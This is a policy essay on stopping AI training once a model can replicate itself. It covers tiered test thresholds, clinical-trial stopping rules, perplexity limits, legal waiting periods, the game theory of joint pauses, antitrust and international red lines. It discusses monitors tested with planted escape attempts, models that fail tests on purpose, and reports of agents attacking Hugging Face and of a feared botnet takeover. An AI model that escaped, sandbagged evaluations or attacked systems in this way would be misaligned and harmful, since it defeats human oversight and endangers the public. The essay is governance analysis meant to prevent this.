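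Finally, a model may cross the red line in the time between two tests. On the UK AI Security Institute's component tests, success rates rose from about 5% to 60% in two years. If the odds of success grew steadily, they multiplied by about 2.3 every six months. At that pace, a 2% success rate would rise to about 4.5% in six months. This is a rough guide, because success at the whole task may rise at a different speed from scores on its components.

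Progress may now be faster. Tech Trenches reports that METR, after evaluating Anthropic from August to October 2026, found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. If replication ability also improved twice as fast, a model at 2% would reach about 10% in six months. This is why the tests are monthly and the yellow line is well below the red one, though even monthly tests could miss an ability that appeared suddenly.

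### A stop in stages

The rewritten line combines early warning, an automatic stop and a later review. Suppose a model succeeds four times in its April test. It has crossed the yellow line, but training continues while the developer isolates the weights, tightens monitoring and doubles the frequency of tests. The developer also begins collecting the evidence it would need to restart after a halt. In June the model succeeds 14 times, which crosses the red line. Training and tool use stop that day, without anyone first having to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

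The stop lasts at least 60 days. Without a minimum, a developer could announce that it had already met the conditions, as OpenAI arguably could have done with Astra. The 60 days give outsiders time to check the claim. They also let managers predict the minimum disruption from a halt and plan for it.

After 60 days, the model stays stopped unless the evidence is good enough. The list written in advance might require that:

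- an outside team, using the model in a sealed environment, has spent 30 days trying to get its weights out of the company and has failed;
- the company's monitoring has caught every one of at least 59 planted escape attempts, which rules out a miss rate of 5% or more.

A developer that can't meet these conditions could instead retrain the model and show that it now scores below the yellow line, after checks that the model isn't failing the tests on purpose.

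Reviewers still have to use judgement, for example about whether the team tried hard enough. They can lengthen the stop, but they can't shorten it or waive an item on the list. They can therefore respond to dangers the drafter didn't foresee, while a company in a hurry has little to gain by pressuring them.

Even with the review, this is a halt rather than a pause-then-judge rule, because a general opinion that the risk is tolerable isn't enough to resume work. The list should contain only safeguards that engineers know how to build, unless the drafter intends a ban.

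### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have used a similar arrangement for decades. Before a large drug trial begins, they write down when a committee will examine the early results and how strong the evidence must be to stop the trial. The committee is independent of the drug company, and the people running the trial usually can't see the results while it is underway. Researchers often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it because the drug works.

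Statisticians set a trial's stopping rules in advance partly because repeated checks produce false alarms. If they looked at a trial five times and used the ordinary 5% standard each time, a drug with no effect would appear to work in about 14% of trials. To avoid this, they may use a stricter standard at each look. Under the 1979 O'Brien–Fleming rule, a result at the first of five looks has to be so extreme that chance would produce it about five times in a million. At the last look, the standard is about 4%, close to the usual 5%.

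Monthly replication tests have the same problem. A model with a 2% success rate is well below the red line, but it has a 15% chance of triggering a halt by succeeding at least nine times in a series of 300 attempts. If its success rate stays the same, the chance of at least one halt over six monthly series is 62%. The drafter should therefore set cut-offs that account for all the tests in a training run, or specify beforehand how many extra attempts can settle a close result.

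Repetition can also help a developer hide a dangerous model. A model with a true rate of 5% has only a 3.4% chance of passing one series. If the developer could run five series and report the best, the chance of having a pass to report would be about 16%. Every attempt therefore has to count, including any the developer calls practice.

The comparison with drug trials has limits because, unlike a drug, a model changes during training and could fail a test on purpose. Medical committees also usually treat the stopping boundary as a guide and consider all the evidence before making a recommendation. They can do this because the harm is mostly confined to the trial's participants. With a model that may be able to escape, it is safer to stop before reviewing the evidence.

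### A limit based on perplexity

Two proposals from November 2026 would regulate AI development more broadly. Neither contains a replication test, but each supplies parts of a stopping rule.

| Part | Perplexity limit (OpenAI) | Waiting period (Amodei) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A shared score, used with other measurements. OpenAI has not proposed a number | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". Amodei's description gives no measure |
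| What stops | Development beyond the limit | Use of the new model to improve future frontier models |
| Who decides | Not specified | A qualified agency could lengthen the wait |
| Resumption condition | Better monitoring, to a standard that OpenAI has not specified | 60 to 90 days have passed |

To predict text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better predictions.

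In his essay, Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that these models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

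He proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's chain of thought. Altman and Brockman backed the idea on 30 November. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can observe what a model is doing. OpenAI concedes that interpreting such standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

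Perplexity has an advantage over a replication test because a developer can measure it throughout training, before anyone gives the model tools or network access. A model would probably also find it harder to hide a low perplexity, because pretraining optimizes the same quantity. Testers could therefore use a fall in perplexity to decide when to repeat the replication test, which would help them catch abilities that appear between scheduled tests.

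A perplexity limit is a poor substitute for a test of self-replication. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and from models learning to reason at length. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress, including gains in planning and tool use, which a model needs to replicate itself. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity.

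Scores are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, which other developers can't normally use. Models divide text into tokens differently, and a longer token is usually harder to predict. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data, divided into tokens in the same way, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring predictions per byte of text instead, which would correct for different tokens but still require shared data.

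Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the score is useful and wants other companies to publish theirs, even if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same family. He says Anthropic prefers tests of capability but hasn't named a specific alternative. Anthropic's preference seems right for self-replication.

Equal steps on the numerical scale may also represent unequal gains in capability. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach that minimum. Limits spaced 0.05 apart could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in capability.

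Most of the stopping rule is still unwritten. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's leaders didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a company broke the rules. Pachocki also set no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

The monitoring milestone also needs a number. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" could mean anything from a research prototype to a system that catches nearly every planted violation. The trial arithmetic could help set that number. A monitor would have to catch 299 planted violations out of 299 to rule out a miss rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Testers would also need to vary the violations so that the model couldn't just learn to avoid one kind.

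### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's proposal would delay one use of a new model instead of limiting how capable the model can be. In the paragraph that Lifland quotes, Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

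The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* confirms both that length and the 14-day length of Anthropic's own experiment, which the company may extend over time.

The purpose is to prevent AI models from building their own successors faster than people can follow. A fixed wait avoids the hardest measurement problem, since nobody has to determine how much of the company's research AI is doing. Lifland likes the approach but thinks the period is too short. His group, the AI Futures Project, modelled how much each measure would delay two milestones:

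| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the legal wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. By comparison, the group calculates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A short wait that applies to every new model can therefore postpone dangerous capabilities by more than a longer delay to one training run while other research continues.

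The proposal does not define "significantly greater capabilities". A developer that released many small improvements might never trigger the wait, unless the law compared each model with the last one that had completed the wait. The law would also need to specify when the wait starts. A developer could use an unfinished model for research during training, so a wait that began only when training ended would miss some of the use it was meant to prevent.

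Exempting safety experiments is also difficult, because a tool that finds errors in them may work equally well on capability experiments. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge whether an experiment is for safety or capability. Tech Trenches objects that he doesn't say whether anyone checks the 14-day wait, records which jobs used the new model or publishes those records. A log of all use during the wait, open to an outside evaluator, would answer much of this objection.

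For self-replication, the bigger problem is that work can resume when the waiting period ends, on day 15 or day 91, even if nobody has tested the model or the tests went badly. Amodei separately wants the government to be able to block training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined administrative process. Lifland supports that power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is too immature. The waiting period would work better if it included the replication test. Testers would have a guaranteed 60 to 90 days, and work on a model that crossed the red line would remain stopped after the period ended.

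## Can a halt hold when rivals are not bound by it?

A developer that halts at a red line may lose customers to a rival that has no such line. The two could avoid this by stopping together, but a joint stop will last only if each can verify that the other has stopped and would lose more than it gained by cheating. As of early December 2026, no agreement or law meets those conditions for self-replication.

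### Illustration 5: two developers and a stop (invented numbers)

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both refuse.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have a half-trained model that has passed a self-replication test. If one continues while the other stops, it takes $5 billion of business from the other. Each company that continues also creates a risk of an escape, which costs *each* company $3 billion on average in damage, lawsuits and lost trust. The table gives the results in billions of dollars, compared with both companies stopping.

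| | Birch stops | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder stops** | Alder 0, Birch 0 | Alder −8, Birch +2 |
| **Alder continues** | Alder +2, Birch −8 | Alder −6, Birch −6 |

If Birch stops, Alder gains $5 billion by continuing and loses $3 billion to the added risk, for a net gain of $2 billion. If Birch continues, Alder loses $8 billion by stopping but $6 billion by continuing, so continuing is again $2 billion better. The same reasoning applies to Birch. Both companies therefore continue and lose $6 billion each, when a joint stop would have cost them nothing.

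The dilemma exists because a company would lose more by stopping ($5 billion in business) than its own model would cost it on average ($3 billion). If Alder put that cost at $6 billion, it would stop whatever Birch did. A company that considers itself unusually careful will estimate its own risk as low, and so be more inclined to continue. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that every company may believe it is unusually careful.

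A promise to stop leaves these payoffs unchanged, but inspection can make cheating unprofitable. Suppose the companies agree to stop, and an inspector has a probability *d* of catching a company that cheats early enough for the other to restart without losing business. A company that cheats undetected gains $2 billion. If the inspector catches it, both companies continue and the one that cheated loses $6 billion. On average, cheating is worth 2(1 − *d*) − 6*d* = 2 − 8*d* billion dollars, which is negative once *d* is above 25%. The threat to restart is believable because, once Birch knows that Alder has resumed, Birch loses less by continuing than by staying stopped.

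A fine helps too, but only if someone can detect the cheating:

| Chance of catching a cheat | Average result of cheating, no fine | Average result with an $8 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +$2 billion | +$2 billion |
| 10% | +$1.2 billion | +$0.4 billion |
| 20% | +$0.4 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| 30% | −$0.4 billion | −$2.8 billion |

A law that reliably imposed a fine of just over $2 billion on any company that continued would make stopping the better choice whatever the other company did. A contract between rivals usually can't do this, because it tends to collapse once one side breaks it. It therefore works only while each company trusts the other to comply. A false accusation could also end the contract, which is a reason to have the inspector confirm a violation before anyone restarts.

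### Does a lone pause only change who leads?

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argues that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone could be less safe.

The usual reply is that a pause serves as a warning to governments and the public. When a company gives up revenue because it fears its own model, they have more reason to believe the danger is real, and governments may pass rules that stop its rivals as well. Williams and Freund expected a pause to alarm people far more than a published risk report would.

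In the illustration, suppose that Alder stops alone and there is a probability *q* that a law quickly makes Birch stop too. Alder then loses 8(1 − *q*) billion dollars on average, compared with $6 billion if it continues, so stopping alone is worth it if *q* is above 25%. If the law took a year to arrive, Alder would lose much of the business anyway, and *q* would have to be higher.

The events of 2026 only modestly support the reply. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Axios, Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he later said the industry might have to pace AI development. Over the next two months, employees, company leaders and the UN Security Council all took up the subject, but the attack probably did more to prompt this than the pause did. By 2 December, eleven weeks after the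 leading companies endorsed a slower pace, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. OpenAI's pauses were short, though, and the broadest lasted 11 days. Nobody has seen what would happen if a leading developer stopped for several months and said it would not resume until it met published conditions.

Calling for a pause without pausing has an even worse record. The 2023 open letter urging a six-month pause on giant AI experiments attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but Felstead notes that no company paused.

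Anthropic's claim also leaves out the direct benefit of stopping. When Alder stops, there is one fewer model that might escape, and a second escape-prone model adds nearly as much danger as the first. Because the public gets most of that benefit, a lone pause at self-replication can be good for the public even when it is bad for Alder, unless the rival uses its new revenue to build something more dangerous sooner.

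### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for joint stops in 2023, before most companies had a framework. Felstead calls it the most developed proposal of its kind and describes five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
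4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

In the earlier example, the developer whose model replicated would notify its competitors, who would stop work on similar models even if their own had not yet replicated. This removes much of the commercial penalty for reporting an alarming result honestly. But it also creates the opposite temptation, because a company that was falling behind might welcome an alarming result that stopped the leaders. The scheme therefore needs a neutral tester and a clear definition of "similar", perhaps based on scores in the component tasks of replication.

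The safety thresholds are defined in advance, so this is a halt rather than a rule to pause first and judge afterwards. Whether it would hold depends on how firmly the developers commit, and firmer commitments are legally riskier.

### Would a joint stop be illegal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright without considering the reasons for them. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

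Felstead compares the legal risk of three versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, because there is no agreement. It is highest if the companies formally agree to pause. The risk falls in between if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still cut another's output.

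Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties between the companies would make a pause hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. A lawful pause without these measures does not change the payoffs in the illustration.

The companies also could not count on a safety defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the deal. But a company could still face years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

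Alleged coordination much looser than a formal pause has already led to a lawsuit. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were accused of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The same month, a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged the companies to negotiate a pacing framework together, with outside verification. That proposal is close to the version Felstead considers most exposed to legal challenge.

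American competition officials doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any company with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that competition law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, by Hanley and Rao (2026) in the *Washington Monthly*, calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

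The officials are probably right about sharing test methods or warnings of attacks, but their assurances apply less clearly to a halt. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement on sharing cyber threat information, and Mondaq notes that it doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern within the companies that working together would attract scrutiny, and Anthropic had asked regulators what they would permit. A company could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before carrying it out, which seems a better first step than assuming the law forbids the plan.

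Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and the statute would also bind rivals that refused to join a voluntary pact, so it would address both the legal problem and the dilemma. He considers it the least likely option in the near term.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

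In its June essay on AI that designs its own successors, Anthropic asked for the *option* of a slowdown or temporary pause. Several well-funded developers in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic made a prediction rather than a promise about its own conduct, writing that if such systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" alongside others.

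The essay acknowledges that a halt would be hard to verify. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, their equipment has many other uses, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have built inspection systems for other technologies, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but according to Anthropic these took decades of work on both equipment and trust.

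Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* reports that critics doubted Anthropic's motives. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, thought the company wanted publicity before its share sale and did not intend to pause. Reuters (2026) reported that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and had just filed confidentially for the sale. Marcus may be right about the motive, but Anthropic's reasons for wanting verification don't affect whether verification would work. A working system would also have tested his claim that Anthropic did not intend to pause, because it would have removed the company's stated reason for continuing.

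In July, employees of frontier companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports more than 1,200 signatories. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi endorses the request and stresses that they did not ask anyone to stop or slow down at that point.

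Dario Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models, in three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
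- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei wants to act now because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, an extreme case of the spread that a red line on self-replication is meant to prevent. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

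*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI, rather than any one company or interest group.

But Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The companies' support for his essay is therefore no evidence that they would accept a halt. His embedded evaluators could still help with a halt by acting as the inspectors in the illustration. A company would benefit from this only if its rivals also admitted inspectors and gave them enough access to notice a hidden training run. In November, OpenAI and Amodei made more specific proposals, for a common capability limit and a waiting period set by law.

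### Entrenched incumbents and a lead for China

Some opponents see the calls for rules as an attempt by large companies to keep out small ones. Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that a large developer can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

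That objection applies much more to general licensing than to a narrow replication line. A stop at self-replication would restrict a small firm only if its model can replicate, although the firm may have to pay for tests. Regulators could keep testing costs low by starting with a short screening test and requiring hundreds of attempts only for models that show some ability to replicate. Exempting all small models would be a mistake, because a model small enough to run on household devices could be especially hard to contain. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and customise.

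A joint stop can still protect incumbents in a way Sacks doesn't mention. If the leading companies set the threshold themselves, they could choose one just above their own models and freeze the ranking of competitors. This is a good reason to have a public body write the test.

The other common objection is that an American halt would give China the lead. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) list foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown. They note that the White House doesn't want to lose its advantage over China.

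Suppose a third company, Cedar, is in a country that won't join an agreement, and its model carries the same risk as the other two. If all three continue, each bears $9 billion of expected damage. If Alder and Birch stop, each still bears $3 billion of expected damage from Cedar's model. If each also loses $5 billion of business to Cedar, its total loss is $8 billion, slightly less than if all three continue. If each loses $7 billion of business instead, its total loss is $10 billion, and both would do better to continue. So a pact that leaves out some developers can be worthwhile, but only if the expected damage it prevents for each member exceeds the business that member loses.

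Governments would also consider strategic losses that no company's accounts include. Amodei thinks coordinated pacing could gain time without sacrificing the American lead, which implies a limited slowdown. A halt of unknown length is harder to reconcile with keeping that lead. But a copy that escaped from a company in either the United States or China could spread in the other country, so each government has a selfish reason to want the other's developers to stop. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* similarly argues that a failure of control would also affect countries outside the coalition, and adds that a closed group will struggle to achieve verification and legitimacy.

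### Can any existing law force a stop?

The EU's AI Act comes closest. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, list models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that the most capable general-purpose models may pose. Developers of such models must assess and reduce these risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

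This is a power to stop sales, so it suits dangers that arise from release but does little about a model that might escape during training in California. The Act also sets no replication threshold at which the Commission must act, so any order would follow a new assessment of the risk.

The Act's code of practice also applies earlier, during development. Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. This rule could in principle stop a training run, but each developer defines what is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way.

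California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks but does not require those frameworks to include a halt. A cautious developer may therefore be legally bound to halt while its rival is bound only to carry out a risk assessment. This could discourage the cautious developer from promising a halt.

As the legislature first passed it, New York's RAISE Act barred developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban did not cover training. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and follows California in requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the New York and California laws as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. On that description,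 SB 315 requires disclosure but provides no power to order a halt.

In September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, and Ya Libnan describes it as an agreement to "self-police". An auditor could expose a broken commitment, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

| Measure | What it can compel | Can it stop training at self-replication? |
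|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk reduction, and restriction or withdrawal of a model from sale | No explicit power to do so |
| EU code of practice | Signatories proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable | Yes, if the developer itself finds the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Publication of a framework and compliance with it | Only if the developer's framework includes such a halt |
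| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Published frameworks and incident reports | No general duty to halt |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure | No |
| White House Accord | Nothing | No |

The US government has nevertheless blocked access to frontier models by other means. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and split the model into restricted tiers. The companies could not waive these restrictions, and the government applied similar reasoning to both competitors. Fortune also notes that the administration acted with few rules and little transparency. Companies can't plan for limits they haven't seen, and the restrictions affected access to finished models, not training. But the episode shows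 that the government can act quickly against a leading developer.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, asking governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" red lines, with robust enforcement. The lines would build on existing treaties and companies' voluntary commitments, and hold every advanced developer to the same thresholds. The two companies in the illustration need a shared threshold that someone can verify.

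With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement, though they discuss AI far more than they used to. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already called for common safety limits and independent verification, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports.

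Groups of willing countries have gone somewhat further. Finland led a declaration calling for AI to stay under human control, though Britain had not signed it by 22 September (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). In November, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed France's Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Losing market access would work like the fine in the illustration. If enough large markets took part, it could put pressure even on a developer whose own government refused to sign.

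The other plans run past the campaign's deadline. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A week later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The target is a summit in November 2027, almost eleven months after the deadline, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

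Burnham's core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check on them, and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. A drafter could derive a halt at self-replication from the first guardrail, but none of the four specifies a capability or requires anyone to stop. Britain's AI Security Institute will propose more detailed standards. It has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Those limitations will make it difficult to write a condition for lifting a halt that developers can meet.

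American opposition is the largest obstacle to a common line. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. AP reports that the American counterpart to Britain's institute has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British one. The United States therefore has many of the leading developers but comparatively little money for inspecting them.

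Talks on autonomous weapons suggest that a treaty could be slow to negotiate. In November, after years of discussion, countries agreed to spend two more years developing a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed military powers including Russia and the United States.

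The United States and China have reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. It doesn't require either country's developers to stop, but it could help with the notification step in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. If copies of a model escaped from an American company, a warning on the first day would let Chinese defenders start removing them while there were still few.
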